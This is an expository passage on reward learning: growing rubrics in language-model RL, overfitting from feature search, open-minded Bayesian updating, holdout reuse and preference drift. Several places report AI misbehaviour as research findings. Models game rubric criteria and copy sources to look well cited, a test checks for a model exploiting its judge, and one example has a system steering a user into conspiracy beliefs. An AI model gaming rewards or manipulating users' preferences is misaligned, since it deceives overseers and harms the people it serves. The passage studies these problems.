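Adding a plausible feature doesn't show that the person cares about it, and her old demonstrations may not show whether she does. For example, a language model might propose "noise from the motors" after the woman has given ten demonstrations, some loud and some quiet. Merker and colleagues, whose method also accepts features from a language model, point out that such variation has two explanations. She may not mind the noise, or she may not have been paying attention to it while she guided the arm, so the robot has to ask her.

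### Rubrics that grow during training

Developers of language models face the same problem with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for judging an answer. Each criterion has a weight, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets it. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight in the rubric. A rubric is therefore a linear reward whose features are written in words, and it can lack a feature just as the kitchen robot can.

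*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model's answers when they compared them without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric didn't mention, such as relevance and conciseness. A better judge makes fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but it can't supply a missing criterion.

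*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) extends the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the model being trained with eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the version from the previous step. Another language model lists differences within each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight new criteria to the ones people wrote.

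One example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a single criterion worth 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that says this scores 9/9, even if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. If the system adds a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant facts, the answer with the solubility fact drops to 9/12, or 0.75, and the answer without it stays at 1.

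Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and unlisted criteria, the upper limit on the error in each training update is proportional to the total weight of the unlisted ones. If these weigh 3 in total, adding a correct criterion of weight 2 lowers the limit by two-thirds. But adding a criterion of weight 2 that nobody cares about raises it by two-thirds. The argument therefore supports adding criteria only if most of them are right.

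To test the method, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. They scored it on 487 new prompts using only human-written criteria, so the system got no credit for satisfying criteria that it had added itself. They also used AlpacaEval, a public test in which a language model picks the better of two answers:

| Criteria used in training | Score on human-written criteria | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
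|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus a fixed general list | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, original model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous step | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Growing the rubric improved the score on human-written criteria by about two points. The gain on AlpacaEval was larger, up to 8.6 points, but it shrinks to between 2.4 and 3.5 after adjusting for length, so longer answers may explain much of it. The fixed general list lowered the score on human-written criteria, so whether a longer rubric helps depends on the content of the new criteria.

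*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a growing rubric to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. A language model searches the web and then writes the first criteria for each question, which stay in use throughout training. At each step, the language model also compares several of the trained model's reports and adds criteria for good points that the rubric missed or for bad habits. One was copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look precise.

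To stop the list from growing without limit, the system drops added criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those with the most varied scores. Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap was still widening during training. The new criteria didn't have to come from a stronger model. Training still gained 4.4 points when the 8-billion-parameter starting model also wrote and judged the criteria, compared with 5.7 points using larger models.

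Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark results. A changing rubric makes the training reward hard to interpret anyway, because a score of 0.8 may reflect different criteria from one week to the next.

In both systems, the model's own recent answers trigger the growth, and a language model decides what to add. The systems can't overfit to the latest human data as Bobu and colleagues feared, because no new human data arrive. They could instead fit the rubric too closely to the model's latest habits. For example, once every report avoids copying, the criterion against copying no longer distinguishes between them, so the system drops it and copying could return. The tests used new prompts and established benchmarks, but neither team asked people after training whether the added criteria matched what they wanted.

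### Controls on growth

Several systems limit how freely a rubric can change. *RARE* (2026) replaces only criteria that no longer distinguish between answers. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the trained model's errors trigger revisions, but the revisions must preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. Its evaluation uses a separate test set and three judges stronger than the one used in training. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a memory to guide its updates. Its instructions to the language model advise few or no changes while training is going well, because drastic changes can destabilise training.

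*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) comes closest to addressing the worry about small amounts of recent data. It develops criteria for improving the software around an AI agent. A new criterion must pass an initial check and then a probation period before it can guide changes. The system ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of their usefulness, so one that looks excellent after three observations can rank below one that looks merely good after a hundred. If a problem disappears, its criterion becomes dormant but can be reactivated if the problem returns. This would deal with the copying example.

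These controls guard against hasty additions, but a model can also learn to exploit a long-standing criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for this by scoring answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different family of models. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge can't produce this pattern, but the test can miss a fault that neither judge detects, such as a criterion that both apply correctly but that people don't care about.

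## Why does rebuilding the space from recent observations overfit?

A learner that recomputes its space picks the features that best explain the human data, then fits the weights to the same data. When there is little data, it often picks a feature that the person doesn't care about, even though the fit looks excellent. FERL collects new data from the person about each missing feature, and some rubric systems try out a new criterion before relying on it, but the procedure that Bobu and colleagues warned about in 2020 does neither.

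### A thousand features and ten comparisons

Suppose the kitchen robot can choose among 1,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the arm passes to the left of the kettle. The woman has compared ten pairs of paths, and in each pair every feature is true of exactly one path. None of these features matters to her. A given feature then agrees with her choice half the time, so it agrees with all ten choices with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. It would look just as convincing if she had picked the path without the feature every time, because the robot would infer that she dislikes it. That doubles the probability to 1/512. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of them fits perfectly is

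1 − (511/512)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

On average, about two of the 1,000 features will fit all ten comparisons. The robot adds one of them, gives it a large weight and ranks all ten pairs correctly, but it will rank new pairs correctly only half the time. With 30 comparisons, each feature's chance of a perfect fit drops to 1 in 537 million, and the chance that any of the 1,000 fits is about 2 in a million.

The final feature's fit to ten comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks because the robot searched many candidates to find it. If an engineer had chosen one feature and one direction in advance, an irrelevant feature would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. But the robot searched 1,000 features, each of which can count for or against a path, so N is 2,000 in the earlier formula for the number of comparisons a class needs. If the robot judges the final feature as though it were the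 only candidate, it is using an N of 1.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe the general problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analysis step that is reliable on fresh data loses that guarantee when it depends on earlier results from the same data. They cite a simulation by Freedman in which an analyst keeps the variables that seem significantly related to an outcome, then runs a regression on them with the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even though none exists.

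They also show how to correct for the earlier steps. If k bits are enough to describe the earlier results, at most 2ᵏ different analyses could have followed, so the chance that the next step misleads rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Naming one of 1,000 features takes about 10 bits and giving its direction takes one more, so the factor is about 2,000. If fitting a weight to a feature the engineer chose in advance would mislead the robot once in a million times, fitting a weight to a feature the robot chose from the data could mislead it up to once in 500 times. If the original chance was 1%, the corrected limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

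### What this means for a handful of corrections

The chance of a false perfect fit depends on both the number of inputs and the number of candidate features:

| Independent inputs | 40 candidate features | 1,000 candidate features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 86% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30 | 1 in 13 million | 2 in a million |

Five corrections are therefore too few to choose even among 40 features. Sixteen would be enough for 1,000, but only if the person is perfectly consistent. Suppose instead that one feature decides 80% of her choices. It matches all ten comparisons only 11% of the time, so an irrelevant feature will usually look better. With 30 comparisons, the real feature matches about 24, and the chance that at least one irrelevant feature matches as many is 76%. With 100 comparisons, the real feature matches about 80, and that chance falls to about one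 in a million.

Recent inputs also tend to be alike. If ten comparisons from one evening involve nearly the same paths, they may provide only as much information as three independent ones. An irrelevant feature then fits all ten with probability 1/4, so about 250 of the 1,000 will. Similarity among features, by contrast, reduces the risk of overfitting. If 1,000 features are so correlated that they behave like 50 independent ones, the chance that any of them fits ten independent comparisons by coincidence is only 9%.

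Rebuilding from recent data is therefore worse than rebuilding from all the data. A robot that redesigned its feature list every evening from that evening's ten comparisons would have an 86% chance of finding a false feature each time, and the false feature would usually be a different one. Pooling three evenings would give it 30 comparisons, enough to rule out nearly all false features. Pooling assumes that the woman's preferences haven't changed over those evenings.

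Some reward learning methods search very large sets of features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that builds features from the demonstrations by joining simpler features with "and". Twenty yes-or-no measurements give 1,350 combinations of up to three, such as "the cup is full and the arm is near the laptop". Many of these overlap, so they behave like fewer independent features, but the search is still much larger than one over the 20 measurements alone.

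### Should old evidence count for a new hypothesis?

A Bayesian learner that adds a hypothesis after seeing the data must assign it a probability. Standard updating can't supply one, because a hypothesis outside the original space keeps a probability of zero.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) proposes an extension called open-minded Bayesianism. The learner keeps a "catch-all" hypothesis that stands for all the hypotheses nobody has formulated yet. When a new hypothesis appears, it takes part of the catch-all's prior probability. The learner sets this prior after the fact, works out how probable the old evidence was under the new hypothesis, and updates as if the hypothesis had been there from the start. The ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same.

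Their example is a food inspector who tests dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for the careful kitchen and 0.00032 for the careless one, so if she started out thinking both equally probable, she is now almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain. If she gives all three hypotheses the same prior, the old results favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 1/0.00032, or 3,125 to 1.

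Wenmackers and Romeijn think it reasonable for her to accept this without ordering another dish. The equal prior is the weak point. Once the data are in, someone can nearly always invent a hypothesis that makes them certain, so a high likelihood alone is little reason to believe it. They suggest setting the prior of a late hypothesis from base rates or other objective information, which can change the answer. Suppose half of all kitchens are careless but only one pack of strips in 10,000 is contaminated. Contamination then has a weight of 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001, and carelessness has 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.00016. The careless kitchen is still the better explanation, though not by much, so the inspector would do well to open another pack.

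The same calculation applies to the robot's features. After ten comparisons, the robot finds that feature 417 matches them all. If it gives "she always follows feature 417" and "she chooses at random" the same prior, the evidence favours feature 417 by 1,024 to 1. But the robot had no reason to pick out that feature before it saw the data. A prior that covers every candidate in the search corrects for the search automatically. If the robot gives half its prior to random choice and divides the other half equally among all 2,000 combinations of feature and direction, feature 417 starts at 1/4,000. If no other feature fits, its probability rises to about 34% after the ten comparisons and would reach 99.8% after another ten matches.

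Wenmackers and Romeijn also consider a version in which the learner assigns the new hypothesis a current probability without going back to a prior. They criticise it for allowing so much freedom that the old evidence might have no effect. Neither version includes a rule for when to look for a new hypothesis, although they note that a low likelihood under every existing one may be a reason to do so. Situational confidence gives a robot such a signal.

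### An endless supply of late hypotheses

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) asked in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* whether such a learner still finds the truth. If an ordinary Bayesian has the true hypothesis on its list, its predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1. An open-minded learner has the same guarantee if it adds only finitely many hypotheses, because after the last addition it is an ordinary Bayesian with a longer list. But if new hypotheses keep arriving, the guarantee can fail even when the true one is already on the list.

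To see how, take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After ten tosses with nine heads, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. Someone now proposes a hypothesis that made this sequence certain and predicts tails next. With a prior of only 1/200, its probability is

0.005 × 1 / (0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0.039) ≈ 11%

if the true hypothesis holds the rest of the prior. The learner's forecast for tails doubles from 10% to about 20%. The next toss will probably come up heads and refute the newcomer, but another can replace it. And the prior needed for this falls exponentially as data accumulate. After 50 tosses with 45 heads, a prior of one in ten million gives a hypothesis of this kind a probability above one half.

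Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that limiting the total prior available to late hypotheses, for example by giving each one half the prior of the one before, isn't enough to prevent overfitting. With a fair coin, every toss halves the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the whole sequence. In their simplest case, each new hypothesis distorts the forecast as much as the last one did, despite its smaller prior, if the wait before it is just one toss longer. The forecasts then go wrong infinitely often.

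In the kitchen, the learner would be a robot that already has the right reward but keeps adding features to explain the woman's latest choices. Each new feature fits the record better than the right reward does, because she sometimes makes mistakes that the right reward doesn't predict. More data make this worse because they contain more mistakes for a new feature to fit.

Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by not letting old evidence count for or against a new hypothesis. When a hypothesis arrives, the learner treats it as though it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did. Its initial probability is therefore just its prior, which can increase only if it predicts later outcomes better than the other hypotheses do. The total prior for late hypotheses is also limited. They prove that, under these two rules, the learner's forecasts for the next outcome converge on the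 true probabilities once someone proposes the true hypothesis, however misleading the other proposals are.

Counting old evidence can give the same answer as ignoring it if the prior covers every hypothesis that could have been proposed. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and someone who tailors a hypothesis to the result could have proposed a different one for each. If these hypotheses equally share a total prior of 1/200, each gets 1/204,800. The tailored hypothesis gives the actual sequence a probability of 1, which is 1,024 times what the fair-coin hypothesis gives it. Multiplying the prior by 1,024 brings the odds back to about 1 in 200, as if the old evidence had never counted. The limited prior failed because it left out the hypotheses that someone would have proposed if the data had been different.

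The inspector's case differs because contaminated strips are a familiar possibility that she could have listed before lunch. Old evidence can fairly count for a hypothesis like that, but it shouldn't count for feature 417 unless the prior accounts for the other 999 features.

Ignoring old evidence also delays the discovery of real gaps. Suppose a new feature lets the robot predict 90% of the woman's choices, while the best rival predicts no better than chance. With a prior of 1/200, the new feature needs about 15 more comparisons to become as probable as the rival. The theorem concerns only forecasts, so it doesn't rule out a misidentified reward. Sterkenburg and de Heide also assume that the truth stays fixed, and they leave open when a learner should accept new proposals.

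### Testing on data that the search never used

The simplest way to correct for a search is to test its result on new data. If the robot picks feature 417 from ten comparisons and then collects ten more, a useless feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly predicting all ten new ones, no matter how many features the robot searched. Holding back ten of 20 existing comparisons provides the same test but leaves only half the data for the search.

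The held-back comparisons must be independent of the ones used in the search. If the robot splits a single evening's comparisons at random, a feature that fits one half by accident may also fit near-copies in the other half, so holding back whole evenings is safer. The test also becomes less reliable as the robot reuses the same held-back comparisons. If it tests 700 useless features on the same ten comparisons, each in only one predicted direction, the chance that at least one passes is about even.

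An engineer can allow for this if the robot draws up the 700 candidates in advance. As Dwork and colleagues explain, the problem is harder when the choice of what to test depends on earlier results from the same held-back set. For example, a robot might have 100 held-back comparisons and 1,000 irrelevant features. For each feature, it checks which direction agrees with more of the 100 choices. The better direction agrees with about 54 on average, only slightly better than chance. But if the robot then predicts each choice by a majority vote of all 1,000 features in their better directions, it will be right on about 99% of the held-back comparisons and half of any new ones.

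Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make held-back data reusable. The learner can examine its training data freely but can reach the held-back data only through the algorithm. When it asks about a candidate, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's average score on the training data with its score on the held-back data.
2. If the two are within a slightly randomised threshold of each other, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new.
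3. If they differ by more, the candidate has probably overfitted. The algorithm returns the held-back score with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of queries the learner can make grows exponentially with the size of the held-back set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. This guarantee requires the held-back data to be independent draws from the source the learner is meant to predict.

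It also needs a lot of data. Suppose the robot wants to ask 1,000 questions, with answers accurate to within 10 percentage points, a 5% risk of failure and a budget of ten overfitted candidates. The theorem then requires about 17 million held-back comparisons. If the robot had fixed all 1,000 questions in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 530. Fewer than 17 million might work in practice, because worst-case bounds like this are usually loose, but the proof wouldn't cover it. Developers of language models have enough data to use the theorem, but a household robot never will.

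Another algorithm in the same work, SparseValidate, suits small data sets better. It answers each question only with yes or no, and stops after a fixed number of yeses. Suppose the robot holds back 30 comparisons, tests up to 100 features and stops after two have passed. However it picks its candidates, it can receive at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 different histories of answers. After any given history, the next candidate is a particular feature, and if that feature is irrelevant it matches all 30 comparisons with probability 1 in 2³⁰. The chance that any irrelevant feature gets through is therefore at most

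100 × 5,051 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.05%

If the person makes mistakes, the test would have to tolerate some mismatches, so it would need more comparisons. But a robot could still use this approach by keeping a few evenings' data untouched and reporting only passes and failures.

### Growing in an order fixed beforehand

A learner can also correct for the search without holding data back, if the engineer decides in advance how the space will grow. In structural risk minimisation, the engineer lists classes of reward functions from simple to complex and gives each a penalty that increases with the size of the class. The learner picks the class with the lowest sum of measured error and penalty.

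The penalty can come from the same calculation as the formula for n. Suppose class k has k features, whose weights can each take ten levels, so that it contains 10ᵏ reward functions. The engineer accepts a total risk of failure of 5% and gives class k a share of 0.05/2ᵏ. Solving the formula for the error margin instead of n gives

penalty = √(ln(2 × 10ᵏ × 2ᵏ / 0.05) / (2n))

Now suppose the best reward misranks 20% of the recorded comparisons with three features, 8% with ten and 3% with forty. To isolate the effect of the penalty, keep these measured errors the same for every amount of data:

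| Comparisons | 3 features | 10 features | 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **56%** | 66% | 114% |
| 500 | 31% | **26%** | 38% |
| 50,000 | 21% | 10% | **7%** |

In each row, the learner chooses the class with the lowest sum, shown in bold. It uses three features with 50 comparisons, ten with 500 and forty with 50,000. The space grows as data arrive, but this growth doesn't cause overfitting, because the penalty for each class already accounts for the search within it.

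A sieve works similarly but sets the size of the class directly from the amount of data. For example, the engineer might allow no more features than the square root of the number of comparisons, which gives 10 features for 100 comparisons and 100 for 10,000. The class has to grow more slowly than the data, or estimation error won't shrink. A robot that adds a feature for every correction breaks this condition.

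Both methods also depend on fixing the order of the features beforehand. A limit of three features offers little protection against overfitting if the robot can pick any three from a pool of 1,000, because there are about 166 million ways to choose them. But with a fixed order, if the feature the woman cares about is number 600 on the list, the robot will take a very long time to reach it.

An engineer can partly avoid this problem by fixing a language for describing features, rather than a list of features, and basing the penalty on the length of the description, as in the earlier bound for compressible rewards. The robot can then invent a feature after seeing the data, as long as nobody changes the language to shorten its description.

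### Spaces with no fixed size

Bayesian nonparametric methods give the learner a prior over models of every size at once, so that the number of parts in use can grow with the data. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, apply this to demonstrations that may come from people with different aims. Their prior is a Dirichlet process mixture, which assigns each demonstration either to a reward function that the learner already uses or to a new one. In the standard form of this prior, the chance that the next demonstration after n others needs a new reward function is

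a / (a + n)

where a is a constant that the engineer chooses. With a = 1, this chance is 1/11 after ten demonstrations and 1/101 after a hundred. The expected number of reward functions is about three for ten demonstrations, five for a hundred and seven for a thousand.

Like a catch-all, this prior reserves a definite probability for something new. It also limits the credit that a new reward function gets for fitting the demonstration that prompted it, because the learner judges the option "new reward function" by averaging over all the possible functions rather than by the one that fits best. Suppose one possible reward function in 1,000 gives a demonstration a likelihood of 0.4, and the rest give it almost none. The average is about 0.0004, so an existing reward function with a likelihood of 0.01 remains the better explanation.

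*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) uses a nonparametric prior to build features. Like the earlier algorithm, its method joins simple features with "and", and the reward is a weighted sum of these combinations. Choi and Kim report that the method found important aspects of the reward in artificial tasks and predicted taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records with high accuracy. Its space is very large but limited to what combinations of the simple features can express.

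Whether a learner with such a prior finds the truth depends partly on how large its set of theories is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves that the learner's probabilities converge on the true theory if it can list all its theories one after another and gives the true one some prior probability. The proof fails for larger sets, such as all functions with real-valued parameters. For those, working out which truths the learner will find is "a delicate problem", although standard results cover smooth models with a fixed number of parameters.

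The most ambitious option is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. No computer can calculate it exactly. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence, so learners need to share substantive assumptions about the world before they can expect to agree.

### Is there still a choice between starting rich and growing?

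There is little difference between a growing hypothesis space and a fixed one when the engineer sets the rules of growth in advance. A learner that uses structural risk minimisation can use the union of all its classes from the start, and the penalties determine how much of it the learner uses. A nonparametric prior also covers the whole space from the start, while the number of reward functions in use grows with the data. Dwork and colleagues make the related point that if a sample is large enough to guarantee accurate results for every function in a bounded class, it makes no difference whether the learner picks functions from that class in advance or in response to the data.

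The choice remains for features the engineer didn't provide for. When the woman pushes the arm away from her body, and nothing in the robot's list or language can express distance to a person, someone has to add that feature afterwards, and no prior or penalty has accounted for the search that produces it. The robot can then test the feature on later inputs, or give it a small prior and ignore the old evidence. FERL takes a related precaution by learning a new feature from separate traces.

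Features from a language model need the same care, because the size of the search is easy to miss. A robot might give the model ten of the woman's comparisons and get back a single feature that explains them all. The model could have produced any of thousands of features and had her choices as input, so the search was much larger than the one candidate the robot received. If the model instead generates ten features from a description of the kitchen, without her choices as input, the chance that an irrelevant one matches all ten comparisons is about 2%.

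## How much weight should the newest human data get?

Pooling comparisons from many evenings protects the kitchen robot against false features, but only if the woman still wants what she wanted on the first evening. Her recent answers can deserve extra weight if her preferences have changed or if the robot now behaves in ways her old answers never covered. But if the robot gives them too much weight, it learns from so few answers that it fits noise.

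### How far back to look

Suppose the robot can carry a cup along a short route close to the woman or a longer route further away. It uses her last n comparisons to estimate how often she currently prefers the longer route. If the true rate is near one half, chance adds an average squared error of about 0.25/n, as it would for n tosses of a fair coin.

Now let the rate drift by r with every comparison. The last n comparisons are on average about n/2 steps old, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by about rn/2. Adding the square of this lag gives

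squared error ≈ 0.25/n + (rn/2)²

The first term shrinks as n grows and the second increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

−0.25/n² + r²n/2 = 0, so n = ∛(0.5/r²)

If the rate drifts by a tenth of a percentage point per comparison (r = 0.001), the best n is about 79. If it drifts ten times more slowly, the best n is about 368. Taking the square root of the squared error gives the typical error in percentage points:

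| Comparisons used | No drift | r = 0.0001 | r = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 79 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 368 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 18.6 |

Using only ten comparisons gives an error of about 16 points in every column. Ten would be the best number only if r were about 0.022, enough to move the woman's rate from 50% to 72% over those ten comparisons. Three would be the best number only if the rate moved by about 14 points with each comparison. A guest at the table might cause such a jump, but then a feature for the guest would explain it better than drift does. Recent data deserve extra weight when preferences drift, but a learner that redesigns its features after a handful of inputs is almost always using too little past data.

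A richer class of rewards needs a longer memory. Suppose that the noise term grows in proportion to the number of weights, k, while the drift term stays the same. The best n is then ∛(0.5k/r²). With r = 0.001, that is 271 comparisons for 40 weights, compared with 79 for one weight. A robot with many weights therefore follows real changes more slowly, or at the same speed but with more noise.

### Has she changed her mind?

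The robot doesn't know r, so it has to work out how much of the variation in her answers is drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured such variation by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

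Much of this could happen without any change in preferences. If patient A's score is two points higher than patient B's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will still pick B 12% of the time, and that she will reverse herself more often when the scores are closer. But Keswani and colleagues found signs of drift. They fitted a separate model to each session, and models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

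The drift was concentrated in the 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. For them, a network trained on one session made more mistakes as the number of later comparisons grew. This trend was significant in three of four tests and smaller for everyone else. Networks trained on these participants also had error rates 16 percentage points higher, on average, than networks trained on the most stable group. Discounting everyone's older data at the same rate would therefore throw away good data from stable people.

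Asking the same questions again can help separate drift from noise. Suppose the woman reverses 15% of her answers within one evening. If she also reverses 15% over a month, her preferences are probably stable and her answers noisy. If the figure rises to 40% over a month, something lasting has probably changed.

Even then, the robot's data wouldn't show why the person had changed. In the kidney study, the participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the rest. A learner should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that learners need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

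Response times may add some of the missing information. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), they reveal how strong a preference is, as a comparison alone gives only its direction. The paper proves that using both can let a reward model adapt correctly to unseen preferences. If the woman reverses an old answer instantly, she may well have changed her mind, whereas a long hesitation suggests she finds the options nearly equal. But people also answer quickly when they aren't paying attention.

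### Fading out old preferences

A learner with a fixed window gives full weight to the 79th most recent comparison and none to the 80th. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, reduce the weight gradually instead. Their method, NS-DPO, trains a language model directly on comparisons and multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight of a comparison halves about every 14 time steps. The estimate is then about as noisy as a plain average over the last 39 steps, from the formula (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary training.

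Son and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. Preferences stayed the same for the first third of the steps, shifted during the second and stayed at their new values for the last. Ordinary training did worst. Gradual discounting and a fixed window reached similar accuracy, though discounting took fewer training steps. Values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 all led to about the same final accuracy. Heavy discounting was probably safe here because even γ = 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 60 comparisons for estimating only eight parameters.

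They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons. One reward model labeled the comparisons from earlier time steps, and a different one labeled the later ones. Discounting beat ordinary training by up to 20 percentage points when the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most pairs. Without a switch, the two methods did equally well. In another test, the preferred answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Brazil, Japan or Germany. Discounting ranked more than 60% of the new pairs correctly, and ordinary training around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference.

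These experiments show that discounting works when preferences have changed a lot and the developer has a reasonable idea of how fast. They don't show that a developer could find the right γ for real people, because all the drift was artificial. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues even used the date of the change to set γ, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Their theory has a similar requirement. It sets

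γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of parameters and T is the number of time steps. With B = 2, d = 8 and T = 100, γ is 0.95. Raising d to 80 raises γ to 0.984, so a richer model again needs a longer memory.

Additional data also helps less when preferences drift. The theory's upper bound on the loss from imperfect learning shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, while standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Sixteen times as much data therefore halves the bound under drift but would cut it to a quarter if preferences were fixed.

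*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) studies a related task that involves no human preferences, predicting how hard each prompt is for a language model whose abilities change during training. Performance dropped significantly when the method weighted all past results equally. It also dropped when the method used only current results, because the estimates became unstable. The researchers did not discount older results for a set of mathematics problems on which training was steadier.

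Often only some people's preferences change, and *PEARL* (2026) proposes selective forgetting for this case. In one simulation, the preferences of 75% of users reversed over three rounds of training and then stayed fixed. Average reward fell sharply at first, then recovered from 0.589 to 0.641 by the tenth round, 3.6 points above a greedy method. *PEARL* attributes this lead to exploration during the drift, which helped once preferences settled. It leaves out endless drift at a constant rate, arguing that real preferences stabilise. If so, the learner should look further back again once the drift stops, because a window of 79 comparisons would then discard good data.

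### When the learner causes the drift

Discounting older data assumes that the learner should follow changes in preferences. But suppose the robot passes a little closer to the woman each week until she gets used to it and stops pushing the arm away. If the robot discounts her old pushes, it loses the evidence that she ever minded. She may have stopped because she learned that the robot is safe or because she gave up correcting it.

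*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In its model, a person's reward function can change in response to what the system does. The instruction to maximise reward is then ambiguous until the designer decides whether to judge each moment by the person's past, present or future reward function.

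Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. He would rate this exposure at −100 at first, but at +100 once he believes the theories. If the system scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, influencing him for three steps gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. They show that under this scoring, the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. A learner that always updates to his newest preferences would score this as a success.

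Relying on Bob's old preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his reward, the system would keep drawing him back to them even if he later rejected them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They point out that regularly retraining the reward model might not end the lock-in, because Bob, still under the system's influence, may ask for more of the same.

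"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either risks undesirable influence on the person or is too cautious. One option is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This can still lead to undesirable influence, and it rules out improvements the system could help her make, as a tutor or therapist might. Another is to allow only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all. In Bob's case, this rules out any action by the system.

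If the system may have influenced the person, a developer can't use a comparison's age alone to decide how much it should count. The developer can give old data less weight and still keep them. If the old and new answers differ greatly, that is a reason to investigate what changed the person, even if the new answers turn out to be the right ones to follow.

### When the model outgrows its data

Fresh data can matter even when preferences stay the same, because training leads a language model to produce answers unlike those in the old comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released language models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the chat model's answers change. Meta therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest version of its chat model before each new round of training. Annotators supplied about 1.4 million comparisons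 in weekly batches, which Meta used to train successive versions.

Meta added the new comparisons to the old ones. Reward models generally became more accurate as the batches accumulated, and they were still improving at the end. The company also held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, which makes it possible to check whether a reward model trained on new data still fits the old data.

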